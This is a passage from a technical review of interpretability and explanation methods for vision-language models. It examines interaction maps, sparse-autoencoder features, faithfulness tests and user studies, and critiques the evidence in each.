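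The model did worst on the colour blue, with 5.5% accuracy on questions where either the correct answer or its own answer was "blue". These questions accounted for 8.8% of all its errors. The heatmaps often marked the right object, but the model answered "orange" for something blue, or "blue" for something orange.

This led the researchers to read the code, including the code for the object detector that processes images for LXMERT. They found that a preprocessing step in the popular Hugging Face repository swapped the red and blue channels. The swap turns orange (RGB 255, 165, 0) into bright blue (0, 165, 255) but leaves white, grey and pure green unchanged.

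Liang and colleagues say that MultiViz located the bug at the prediction stage rather than in perception or cross-modal interaction. But the colours were swapped before the image reached the detector, so the fault was at the start of perception. The model could still find the right object because swapping colours leaves shapes largely intact. The feature pages pointed to the right concept, but the heatmaps suggested the wrong stage.

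The researchers also tried to repair the model without correcting the code. They chose 500 extra questions from a separate set of 50,000, retrained only the last layer on them, and measured the change in accuracy on 60,000 test questions. The blue cases in the table are the 1,729 test questions where the correct answer or the original model's answer was "blue". The gains are averages over ten runs, in percentage points.

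| How they chose the 500 questions | Gain on blue cases | Gain on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Model least certain of its answer | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two features unrelated to colour | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| One colour feature and one other | 27.5 | 1.0 |
| Two colour features | 30.5 | 1.2 |

Choosing questions by the model's uncertainty didn't help because the model was confident in its wrong colours. Choosing them by the two colour features worked much better, which is good evidence that people had named those features correctly. Retraining the last layer can work because the swapped colours are still distinct, so the model only needs to learn new names for them. However, the comparison doesn't include the obvious alternative of choosing 500 questions that contain the word "colour", which would require no internal features.

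### Would a table of errors have found the bug?

A table of correct answers against the model's answers would very probably have exposed the problem. The blue cases make up about 3% of the test questions but nearly 9% of the errors, so sorting the table by number of errors should have put them near the top. Such a table also provides figures like the 5.5% accuracy. It would have shown the model answering "orange" for blue and "blue" for orange, which points to the colour channels more directly than a feature for "questions about colour" does. Liang and colleagues don't report trying this, so the case shows that MultiViz can help users find a bug, but not that they needed it to find this one.

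Internal features could be more useful than a table of answers when one cause produces many different wrong answers. For example, a model that fails whenever a question refers to a partly hidden object may give wrong colours, numbers and names, so no single cell of the table would stand out. Free-text answers are also hard to arrange in a table.

The two approaches combine easily. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a notebook tool for text classifiers. Its first page shows a table of correct and predicted labels next to a histogram of how often each internal feature is active. Users can then study how particular features relate to the model's errors.

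### Features shared by image and text

The individual numbers in a layer often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. Newer tools therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One common type works in three steps:

1. It computes a score for every feature in the dictionary.
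2. It keeps only the k highest scores and sets any negative ones among them to zero.
3. It rebuilds the original vector by adding up the kept features' directions, weighted by their scores.

Training makes the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible. If image and text tokens share one dictionary, the same feature can respond to a word and to a picture of what the word names.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature after the words that activate it most, and compares those words with the images that activate it most. With a vocabulary of 98,619 words and a sample of 80,000 images, it found that the words and images agreed for most features. The "dog" and "cat" features responded to photographs, abstract logos and printed words. Such names can still be too broad or too narrow. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it can be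 hard to tell whether a "dog" feature represents dogs, one breed or even an action. The paper reuses a dictionary from the language model, so that visual tokens activate features that already have textual descriptions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to explore how image and text representations align in LLaVA 1.5.

A shared feature doesn't always indicate a cross-modal interaction. In a dual encoder that compares two vectors of shared features, each feature adds one term to the dot product, so listing the largest terms shows what the match depends on. In a fusion or generative model, however, a "skunk" feature might respond to the word and the picture separately, and later layers might add the two responses. Mixed differences of the feature's total activation and of the model's output would show whether the activation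 or the output depends on the combination of word and picture, beyond their separate effects.

Large feature dictionaries are also hard to display. Most viewers rank features by how often or how strongly they activate, but *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) argues that ranked lists work poorly for finding families of related concepts or rare, isolated features. Its tool, Concept Explorer, arranges a language model's features on a map by the similarity of their descriptions, and the user zooms in from broad groups to single features. Concept Explorer and SAEfarer are both for text, and a map of related features doesn't show which word and image patch activated them together. For models that also take images, VisualScratchpad shows active concepts beside attention maps.

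### Tracing a prediction to training examples

A feature page shows what activates a feature, but not which training examples led the model to use it. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) present MOSAIC, which links a prediction to training examples, then to shared features, and finally to phrases and patches in those examples. They tested it on small versions of Qwen and Gemma with three tasks: captions for photographs taken by blind people, findings in chest X-rays, and questions about everyday scenes.

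MOSAIC first trains a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model. Besides rebuilding the vectors, the training encourages each visual feature to be active in only a few connected regions, and encourages a phrase and its matching region to activate the same features. MOSAIC then estimates how giving more weight to a training example would change the loss on the prediction being explained:

influence = −g*ᵀ C⁻¹ gᵢ.

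Here g* is the gradient of the loss on that prediction, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training example i, and C approximates how the loss curves as the model's weights change. A negative value means giving the example more weight in training would lower the loss on the prediction. To divide the influence among features, MOSAIC multiplies each feature's activation at each word or patch of the training example by the rate at which the influence changes with that activation.

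For a photograph of a medicine bottle, the influential training examples included cough medicine and similar containers. Their main features picked out medicine, bottles and the wooden surface underneath. The feature scores are first-order, so a phrase and an image region can both score highly for the same feature without interacting.

The features were much more localised than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. On scene questions with Qwen, the average share of patches where a feature was active fell from 68.8% to 12.0%. This makes the display easier to read, but the training directly rewards localised features, so their compactness isn't evidence that the model itself works with such compact concepts. The links between phrases and regions have a similar weakness, because Yao and colleagues use the model's attention to match regions to phrases during training, and they acknowledge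 that attention can be a noisy guide.

Removing features gives stronger evidence that they matter. On scene questions with Gemma, removing the 256 most influential features changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% for the 256 most active features. Keeping only the 64 most influential features preserved the original answer in 75.0% of cases, compared with 48.3% for the 64 most active. But the influence scores use the gradient of the loss on the explained prediction, whereas the activation ranking doesn't use the output. A fairer baseline would rank features by their direct effect on the answer, without using any training examples. Even if MOSAIC clearly beat that baseline, confirming that it had found the right training examples would require retraining the model without them, which Yao and colleagues leave to future work.

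Yao and colleagues also recomputed the influences after removing the image. Feature rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80 across six combinations of model and task. Rankings of training examples had correlations between −0.80 and −0.56. They conclude that the image strongly changes which training examples support a prediction, while the concepts remain more stable.

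The negative correlations are surprising because they would be near zero if removing the image merely scrambled the ranking. They mean that the most influential examples tend to become the least influential. This might be a real effect, but it could also come from how the comparison handles shortlists. If the method picks separate shortlists of training examples with and without the image, and ranks any example missing from a list last, two equally long lists with nothing in common would have a correlation of about −0.86. Scoring one fixed set of training examples under both conditions would rule this explanation out.

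## Testing whether an interaction map reflects the model

An interaction map is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large trained model, so researchers test what should follow if the map is faithful. If a patch matters, removing it should change the output. If a word names an object and the model works sensibly, the word's strongest score should fall on that object. These tests rest on different assumptions, and a map can do well on one and badly on another.

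### Removing the highest-scoring units

A deletion test removes input units in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the highest-scoring units are the ones the model relies on, the output falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts with everything removed and adds the highest-scoring units first, so a good map gives a large area.

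Moeller and colleagues removed or inserted units in one input and left the other intact. The table shows the areas for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. Interaction-CAM is a simpler gradient method, and the embedding product multiplies each patch's internal vector by each word's.

| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
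|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Embedding product | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

Integrated Jacobians clearly outperform the other methods on images, but those methods hardly differ from a random order. On text, InteractionLIME performs about as well as integrated Jacobians. It did slightly better on a LAION model fine-tuned on Coco, with 4.05 against 4.32 for deletion and 9.89 against 9.26 for insertion.

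The test is also a weak check on which word each patch interacts with. Ranking the patches requires a single number for each, presumably the sum of its scores with all the words in the caption, and that sum doesn't show which word the patch interacts with. If a map assigned each patch's scores to the wrong words, the test would still remove the patches in the same order and produce the same curve.

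Masking whole pairs, as Kim and colleagues did, comes closer to testing the pairs, but it also removes each unit's own effect and its interactions with all other units.

### Pointing at the object

For each object that a caption mentions, the pointing game checks whether the patch with the highest score for that word lies inside the box that people drew around the object. Moeller and colleagues ran it on about 3,500 image-caption pairs from Coco. With OpenAI's CLIP, the top patch was inside the box in 79.0% of cases for integrated Jacobians, 54.6% for Interaction-CAM, and 34.9% for InteractionLIME. On Flickr30k, the two best methods scored 72.1% and 51.4%.

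Unlike the deletion test, this one checks whether a score belongs to the right word. However, a miss may occur because the map is wrong about the model or because the model is wrong about the picture. Moeller and colleagues take a higher score as evidence for a better explanation when the model is fixed, and for a better model when the method is fixed. In the latter case, for example, the LAION model's score rose from 63.3% to 83.2% after further training on Coco.

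The test is safer for comparing methods on one model, because the model's errors are then the same for every method. It still favours methods that tend to highlight objects. If the model relies on the field around a baseball bat, a map that correctly highlights the field scores lower than one that outlines the bat. Integrated Jacobians' lead of 24 points is probably too large to come from this bias alone, particularly as they also won the image deletion test, which uses no boxes. A lead of two or three points would be much weaker evidence that a method is better.

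### Four pictures and up to four names

Baniecki and colleagues designed a harder version. They combined four ImageNet photographs, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, into one image and wrote captions that name one to four of the objects.

Their score covers every pair of a name and a patch, not just the top patch. A positive score counts as correct if the patch belongs to the named picture, and a negative score counts as correct if it doesn't. The result is the correct share of all absolute scores. These are the averages over 500 inputs for the CLIP version with 49 patches:

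| Method | One name | Two names | Three names | Four names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (first-order) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

First-order methods fail this sanity check, as Baniecki and colleagues conclude, but such methods could hardly have passed it, because they produce only one map of the image for all the names. With four names, each patch is right for one and wrong for the other three, so a map without negative scores gets exactly 0.25 however accurate it is. With two names it can't exceed 0.5, and with three it can't exceed 0.33. Grad-ECLIP's results are close to these limits, so its fall from 0.68 to 0.28 is mostly due to the number of names. The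 fall confirms that one heatmap can't show which word goes with which object, but it isn't evidence that Grad-ECLIP measures first-order importance badly.

The paper gives 0.25 as the score of a random baseline, which holds for maps with only positive scores. If the signs are also random, half of all pairs are correct by chance and the score is 0.5. Both pairwise methods still score well above 0.5.

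It's unclear why integrated Jacobians score better as the caption gets longer. A quarter of the pairs match at every caption length, so the way the score counts pairs doesn't explain the rise. Their score also rises on the CLIP version with 196 patches, from 0.73 to 0.87, while FIxLIP with p = 0.5 stays near 0.81.

This version of the game also mixes the model's errors with the explanation's, because it assumes that CLIP *should* lower the similarity for every mismatched pair. On COCO photographs, Moeller and colleagues found negative scores for only about two thirds of mismatched objects. If CLIP treats some mismatches as weak support, a map that shows this faithfully loses points. Baniecki and colleagues also ran FIxLIP on SigLIP-2 and got about 0.89 with four names, against 0.85 for CLIP. They conclude that cross-modal interactions can explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully, but the higher score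 may instead reflect that SigLIP-2 is better at telling the pictures apart.

### Why two deletion tests disagree

Integrated Jacobians score best in the image deletion test of Moeller and colleagues, but poorly in the one that Baniecki and colleagues ran on 1,000 COCO pairs. This is partly because the first test compares them with methods that are close to random on images, while the second compares them with FIxLIP. The tests also measure different things.

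The second test removes words and patches together. For each number k, it searches for the k units that should give the highest output according to the map and the k that should give the lowest, using the same step-by-step search as FIxLIP's display of groups. It then runs the model on both sets and adds up the differences in output over all k. A random map scores 0 on average.

To do well on this test, a map has to predict the model's output for any mixture of words and patches, including the part that doesn't come from interactions between the modalities. Integrated Jacobians provide only cross-modal scores, which Baniecki and colleagues think is why they do badly. FIxLIP also fits the individual effect of each word and patch, and the interactions within the caption and within the image.

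This can happen even if every cross-modal score is exactly right. Suppose a dual encoder adds 3 points for pairing the word "cup" with the cup's patch, and 2 points for pairing "plate" with the plate's patch. The word "plate" also adds 0.8 points with any picture, and the plate's patch adds 0.8 points with any caption. Integrated Jacobians correctly give the two pairs scores of 3 and 2.

With the caption whole, removing the cup's patch lowers the score by 3 points and removing the plate's patch lowers it by 2.8. Removing the matching words has the same effects when the image is whole. So the map gets the order right when only one input changes. But if the test is to find the best two units across both inputs, the map's top pair is "cup" and its patch, which give 3 points. "Plate" and its patch would give 2 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.6. FIxLIP fits the separate effects of each word and patch, so it selects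 "plate" and its patch.

The failure matters if the user wants to know which parts of the input produce the similarity, but not if they want to know which word interacts with which patch. A better test of word-patch interactions would hide random groups of words and patches, compute the mixed difference for each group from four runs, and compare it with the sum of the map's scores for the same words and patches. Separate effects and interactions within a modality cancel in the mixed difference, so the test would compare the methods only on what both are meant to measure. A dual encoder would need few extra encodings, because the same masked images and captions can be combined in many ways.

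### Testing FIxLIP on the task it was fitted to

Baniecki and colleagues also draw 1,000 random masks for each image and caption, run the model on the masked inputs, and compute the rank correlation between its outputs and the map's predictions. They use ranks because the other methods' scores aren't on the same scale as the model's similarity scores. The correlation is about 0.5 for methods that don't fit masked outputs and considerably higher for FIxLIP.

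FIxLIP has an obvious advantage in this test because it fits its scores to minimise error on the same kind of masked input. Drawing new masks for the test guards against overfitting to particular masks, but the stand-ins for missing patches and words are still the ones FIxLIP used. Integrated Jacobians use different stand-ins, so the test measures how well they predict the effect of an intervention other than the one they describe.

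Some evidence suggests that FIxLIP's advantage extends beyond the masks it was fitted on. The version fitted with 70% of units visible also did well on masks that left only 30% visible, though the version fitted at 30% did much less well at 70%. Testing all methods with a stand-in for hidden units that none of them uses, such as patches from another photograph, would be a stronger check.

Baniecki and colleagues would reasonably reply that they define faithfulness as predicting masked outputs, so a method designed for this should perform best. The result then shows that FIxLIP does what it was designed to do, but not that this is the right aim for explaining a complete image and caption. Kim and colleagues also let a test shape their method, though to a lesser degree. They chose the attribution method for their experts because it did best in their masking test.

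### Inputs the model has never seen

Moeller and colleagues mention a well-known criticism by Hooker and co-authors that deletion tests, like all masking, produce inputs unlike the training data. A method and a test that both use masking can therefore agree because they share this flaw, even if the interaction map doesn't reflect the model.

FIxLIP can keep more units visible by raising p. In Baniecki and colleagues' deletion test, p = 0.7 worked better while less than half of the input was missing, and p = 0.3 worked better after that. This control is useful but only partly solves the problem, because with 49 patches and ten words, p = 0.7 still hides about 18 units at a time, and a user who wants a map of the complete input has no natural p to choose.

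Moeller and colleagues test the map with altered captions, called hard negatives, which replace one object's name with another's. Both captions are ordinary sentences, and the photograph is unchanged. If the map is faithful, the new name should score lower with the original object's box than the original name did.

Because the scores add up to the mixed difference, a fall in similarity must appear somewhere in the map, unless the two captions differ just as much when paired with the black image. The test checks whether the fall appears at the right word and the right place. A map whose changes had random signs would succeed half the time, so 74.1% on template-based captions is a moderate result and 95.2% on hand-made captions is a strong one.

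This is the most natural of the tests on CLIP, but it checks only the direction of the change, so a map could pass while showing a tiny fall where the model's output drops sharply. It also covers only words that name objects. Running the competing methods on the same captions would show whether integrated Jacobians still outperform them on inputs the model handles normally.

### Sanity checks without randomisation

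A map can look convincing and still have little to do with the model. An edge detector, for instance, outlines the objects in any photograph without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks in 2018. One replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. If the map stays the same, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

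Liang and colleagues report that MultiViz passes both the data check and the model check, but by their description they randomised neither labels nor weights. For the data check, they note that the visualizations differ between examples and labels. For the model check, they note that two trained models give different maps on CLEVR and on Flickr30k.

These tests are much weaker. The edge detector would pass the first part of the data check, since it draws a different map for every photograph. The model check compares two models with different architectures, so their maps could differ because of how each network divides up an image, regardless of what it has learned. The real test would take little compute for the second-order gradient. It would involve randomising MDETR's weights, recomputing the map for the same word, and checking whether the objects still stand out.

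Sanity checks can rule a method out, but even a properly passed check can't show that the method's scores are right. A map of pure noise also passes, because it changes whenever anything changes.

### Models trained to use a known strategy

Another approach is to train a model whose strategy is known, then check whether the explanation reveals it. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of MDETR on grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. The first copy's training data includes extra red squares on the wrong side of the circle, so the model must use the positions. In the second copy's data, the total number of red squares always equals the answer, so the model can ignore "left of the blue circle".

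The trained models behave as intended. The first model answers almost every question correctly. The second is perfect on its own kind of data, but its accuracy drops to 49% on the first model's kind. On sparse grids of that kind, it gets 8% of counting questions with two reference objects right and 14% of those with three, but it still correctly answers every question without a spatial relation.

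Belsare and colleagues then compared the explanations with the shapes that determine the answer. They measured how much of each map's total falls on those shapes and how well the highlighted area overlaps them.

- MultiViz's gradient put about 44% of its map on the relevant shapes for both models, and its overlap score was below 0.05 out of 1.
- DIME's maps were spread widely, with an overlap of about 0.20.
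- MultiSHAP had an overlap above 0.50. It put 61.6% of its map on the relevant shapes for the spatial model and 68.9% for the shortcut model.

MultiViz's poor overlap is the clearest failure, and it fits the scattered gradients that Liang and colleagues found in CLIP. The other results are less damning than Belsare and colleagues suggest when they conclude that MultiSHAP "structurally prefers the spurious model". The figures probably come from each model's own data, and the shortcut data contain no red squares on the wrong side, so a map of all red squares would highlight the same shapes as a map of only the correct ones. The spatial model's data contain many distractors, which makes its maps harder to get right.

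MultiSHAP highlighted these distractors for the spatial model. Belsare and colleagues interpret this as MultiSHAP's inability to represent the spatial condition. They may be right, since the condition involves at least a direction, a target and a reference object, which is more than a pair. The scores could also be accurate for the inputs MultiSHAP uses. It hides the blue circle in about half of its random sets. If the model counts every visible red square when the circle is hidden, a red square on the wrong side does interact with the word "red".

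The claimed ground truth also has a gap. Belsare and colleagues argue that changing any irrelevant shape leaves the answer unchanged, so an explanation that marks one must be unfaithful. Removing a green triangle to the left of the circle does leave the answer unchanged, but turning it into a red square raises the count by one. So even in this simple world, which shapes matter depends on how they are changed.

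### When a shortcut is an interaction

Belsare and colleagues' conclusion about the overall measures is mistaken, or at least doesn't follow from their experiment. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to cross-modal interactions, which they call a hallucination because the model only matches words to shapes.

Matching words to shapes is an interaction. Suppose one grid has three red squares and one blue circle, and another has one red square and three blue circles. Asked about red squares, the shortcut model answers 3 for the first grid and 1 for the second. Asked about blue circles, it answers 1 and 3. The mixed difference is 3 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 4. It would be 0 if each answer were the sum of a question score and an image score, so EMAP correctly reports a large interaction. It can't distinguish a simple interaction from a more complicated one, and Hessel and Lee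 never claimed that it could.

Belsare and colleagues also expect a good measure to rise with the number of reference objects in the question. But for the spatial model, going from one reference object to three lowered EMAP's estimate from 0.821 to 0.673 and InterSHAP's from 0.921 to 0.629. A question that takes more steps to answer doesn't necessarily give interactions a larger share of the output. With three conditions, few positions on the grid qualify, and in sparse grids 37.2% of the answers are 1. When answers vary less from grid to grid, there may be less for the interaction to explain.

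The design is still valuable because two models with the same architecture and known, different strategies make a much sharper test than two unrelated models. To test measures of interaction, one of the two models should be additive, for example by adding a score for the question's wording to a score for the number of shapes. A sound measure would give that model zero interaction on the scale where it is additive.

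*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) builds interactions into the data instead. It assigns each synthetic example to redundancy, uniqueness or synergy, and fills the dimensions belonging to the other types with random noise. A data set can then contain, for example, one quarter unique and three quarters redundant examples. This provides a known answer for checking methods that decompose information in data. Testing a map of a trained model would also require checking that the model had learned to use the information in the same way.

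### Limits on what any map can predict

Moeller and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and co-authors (2024) that attribution methods have fundamental limits. They therefore advise caution, especially when drawing conclusions about what would happen if a feature were different.

Two classifiers can have the same joint score but respond differently to a small change in the picture. For the smooth skunk classifier, integrated Jacobians give the caption and the picture a joint score of 4, which is correct for the change from the harmless references to the insult. A second classifier that multiplies the two inputs directly, as 4 · t · v, would also get a joint score of 4, where the caption t and the picture v each run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (insulting). If the picture then moves a tenth of the way back towards the harmless one, the second classifier's output falls to 3.6, while the smooth classifier's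 stays at 4.00 because its curve is flat there.

The two maps are identical, and a deletion test that replaces the whole picture gives the same result for both. Neither the map nor the test shows how the model would respond to a slightly different picture, so the user has to run the model on that picture to find out.

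## What users learn from pictures and what numbers add

People may learn nothing from a map that matches the model exactly. To test whether they learn anything, researchers usually show them the map and ask them to predict what the model will do. If the map helps them understand the model, they should predict better than people who haven't seen the map.

### Predicting a model from ordinary heatmaps

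In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations helped 280 crowd workers predict how a visual question-answering model would behave. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Attention maps, a gradient-based heatmap and bars showing the model's confidence made no significant difference to either task.

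Workers who saw the model's real answer after each of the first 50 images predicted 51.11% of its exact answers on the next 50, compared with 21.27% for workers without feedback. They learned patterns in its answers, for example that it usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture shows. Feedback also raised workers' accuracy at predicting failures from 62.66% to about 76%. A small neural network that received only the model's answer probabilities reached 81%, so the probabilities contained information about failures that people didn't get from the pictures.

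The study covered only seven questions, and its heatmaps gave one score per unit, so it doesn't show that interaction maps are useless. It does suggest that a map should teach people more than they would learn from 50 examples of the model's answers, which take almost no effort to produce. While piloting the tasks, the researchers also found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

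Two later studies were more favourable. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) had 90 people predict, over 10,513 trials, whether a model would answer correctly. People who saw explanations did better overall, but the gain was statistically significant only on questions the model got wrong. The significance test appears to treat every trial as independent, although each person contributed dozens or hundreds, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Some of the explanations included human-written labels and descriptions of the images, so part of the gain may not come from information about the model.

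Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank four types of question by how well a model answered them, with ten people per group. For one model, attention maps raised the correlation between people's final rankings and the correct one from 0.611 to 0.921. For the other, it rose from 0.757 to 0.805, which wasn't significant. The correct ranking was the same for both models, with questions about actions first and counting last. The large gain is therefore partly due to one group of ten people who did unusually badly without maps.

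### The MultiViz study

In 2022, Liang and colleagues tested interaction maps by asking people to predict a model's answers from MultiViz pages. For each data set, five groups of three people saw the same 20 cases, and each group saw one more stage of the tool than the group before. People chose between two sentiments, among ten film genres, or, on VQA, from up to four answers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

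| Stages shown | VQA | Film genres | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap for each modality | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| + interaction maps | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| + internal features in this case | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| + other examples that activate the features | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| + weights of the features (full tool) | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

Each cell contains 60 predictions, from three users who each saw 20 cases. On VQA, interaction maps raised the number of correct predictions from 33 to 39, a gain of 10 percentage points. Even if we treat all the predictions as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 27. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that the users without interaction maps each got 11 cases right, while those with maps got 12, 13 and 14. If the maps had no effect, all three users with maps would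 still outscore all three without them one time in 20. With only three people per group, the group with maps may also have been better at the task to begin with.

The gains were smaller on the other data sets, with two more correct predictions for film genres and three for sentiment. (The printed 53.7% is probably a misprint for 53.3%, or 32 of 60.) Liang and colleagues were surprised that interaction maps helped with film genres, a task that didn't seem to need interactions, but a gain of two predictions is too small to need an explanation.

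The evidence for the full tool is stronger. On VQA, its users got 49 of 60 cases right, 16 more than the users who saw only heatmaps. In a follow-up with 100 cases, users of the full tool scored 80%, so the original 20 cases weren't unusually easy.

However, no group worked without pictures. A user can answer the question from the photograph and assume that the model gives the same answer. Lyu and colleagues give LXMERT's accuracy on VQA as 72.5%. It was probably lower in this study, which excluded yes-or-no questions, but users who simply answered correctly might still have matched the model more often than the 55% achieved with heatmaps.

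The pages may also have revealed the answer, because MultiViz chooses which features to show by their weights for that answer. If the examples that activate those features are all photographs of dogs, a user can pick "dog" without learning how the model combined the question with the image. This could also explain the perfect scores on sentiment.

### Are pairwise pictures necessary?

The MultiViz study doesn't support the claim that visualising pairwise interactions is necessary for understanding complex multimodal models, although Baniecki and colleagues cite it for this. Its interaction maps for VQA came from DIME, which gives one interaction score per region or word rather than one per pair. The film and sentiment pages used second-order gradients for selected words, which are closer to pairwise scores, but the gains on those data sets were only two and three predictions.

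Another group of three users saw only the features' weights and the examples that activate each feature, with first-order heatmaps. They had no interaction maps, but they predicted 71.7% of LXMERT's answers, compared with 65.0% for users who had ordinary heatmaps and interaction maps. People can therefore do fairly well at this task without interaction maps.

Users of the full tool scored ten points higher than this group, but they also had several displays besides the interaction maps. A group with everything except the maps would have shown how much the maps contributed. In 80.0% of cases, users of the full tool said the feature pages helped more than the overview, which contained the interaction maps.

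Users may still need pairwise scores for other tasks. They need them to find out which word a model links to which object, because the cup and plate models produce the same heatmaps. This conclusion is based on what the methods compute, not on a study with users.

### Confidence and agreement

Liang and colleagues also asked people to sort a model's errors into failures of perception, failures of cross-modal interaction, and failures to draw the right conclusion from both. For each data set, five people used MultiViz and five saw only the input, the correct answer and the model's answer. Since nobody knew the true causes, the researchers measured people's confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

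| | Confidence without MultiViz | With MultiViz | Agreement without MultiViz | With MultiViz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 2.15 | 4.21 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| CLEVR | 2.72 | 4.12 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

These large differences don't show that people found the right causes. If a page displayed a random category next to each error, people who trusted it would agree perfectly with one another. Liang and colleagues first placed the fault behind one group of LXMERT's errors at the wrong stage, and later traced it to swapped colour channels.

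In another experiment, people named the concepts behind 12 internal features. Agreement was 0.18 when they saw one highlighted example, 0.60 when they also saw other examples that strongly affected the feature, and 0.69 when those examples had heatmaps too. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing more examples, much as in the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

Lyu and colleagues had five people judge whether the text, the image, their interaction, or a mixture dominated each of 52 LXMERT predictions. Average confidence rose from 2.23 with ordinary LIME heatmaps to 3.77 with DIME, and agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57. But everyone saw the LIME heatmaps first and then judged the same case again with DIME, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

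This question could have been answered without annotators from DIME's table of outputs, which gives the contributions of the text, the image and their interaction in logits. For the insult in the first skunk classifier, all three are 1, so the correct answer is a mixture. Comparing the annotators' choices with these numbers would have shown whether the annotators interpreted the heatmaps correctly.

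Lyu and colleagues also used DIME to sort 118 VQA examples by how well the model had identified the relevant parts of the image. They report that the model fully identified these parts in 69 examples. However, the three categories in their table add up to 138, and the 20 extra examples are all among the model's correct answers. If the mistake is in the "fully" category, that category's share falls from 58% to 42%.

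*Believing without Seeing* (2025), a larger study, suggests why confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. It tested scores for the quality of vision-language models' explanations, with 300 annotations per setting. In one setting, "unsure" responses fell from 65.3% after the first stage to 5.0% after the third, while accuracy among people who gave an answer went from 67.3% to 63.5%. People probably took longer to decide the hard cases, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the explanations made anyone worse at the task. But by the third stage, people answered almost every case and got more than a third of those answers wrong.

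Some recent work measures only how good the pictures look. For *Saliency-R1* (2026), 12 volunteers rated heatmaps for ten visual questions, and the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5 after the model was trained to produce better-aligned maps. The volunteers judged whether a map was coherent and relevant to the question, the model's reasoning and its answer. They didn't have to predict anything, so a convincing but unfaithful map could score well.

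A text encoder may split "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us", and a map of these fragments is hard for a doctor to read. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* groups related words before running FIxLIP, so the whole term gets one score with each patch. On short captions, grouping improved the score on a deletion test from 0.73 to 0.79. On long captions, the ungrouped version did slightly better, which the paper attributes to the model's attention to irrelevant words. If the model does respond to those words, the grouped map leaves out part of its behaviour. The claim that grouping helps in the clinic needs to be tested with clinicians.

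### When to use a number and when to use a map

None of these studies gave users an interaction measure such as EMAP or InterSHAP, so they can't show whether people learn more from pictures or from numbers. The choice between them has to depend on what each method computes.

A measure is better than a map for finding out whether a model uses interactions at all, because it can cover a whole data set. One map can show that an interaction occurs for one input if the scores are larger than their sampling error, but blank maps for a few inputs don't rule out interactions elsewhere. Adding up a map's scores isn't a good substitute. Wang and Wang sum the absolute pair scores in MultiSHAP to get a total interaction strength, but random errors can't cancel in this sum, so even an additive model gets a positive total. With 490 pairs and a standard error of 0.01 per pair, an additive model's total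 would be about 3.9.

Users need a map or a table of pair scores to find out which units interact. In their study of brain tumours, Swift and colleagues tried to make InterSHAP more detailed, with little success. Scoring individual patches of a microscope slide would have taken over 50,000 model runs per patient, and scores for groups of genes changed too much between training runs.

EMAP tests whether interactions help accuracy. A map can suggest a reason for an error, such as a link between a word and the wrong object, but it can't show how often such links help or hurt.

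A measure also makes it easier to compare two models, because researchers can estimate its uncertainty. Swift and colleagues resampled their results and found that InterSHAP was 1.79 points lower for the cross-attention model than for the plain network, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 3.12 points. The gated model was 0.37 points lower, with an interval that included zero. Two maps side by side don't show how uncertain a difference is. Maps can also differ even when the interaction is the same. If one model divides an image into 49 patches and another into 196, the same interaction may be spread over four times as many patches, and each will look fainter.

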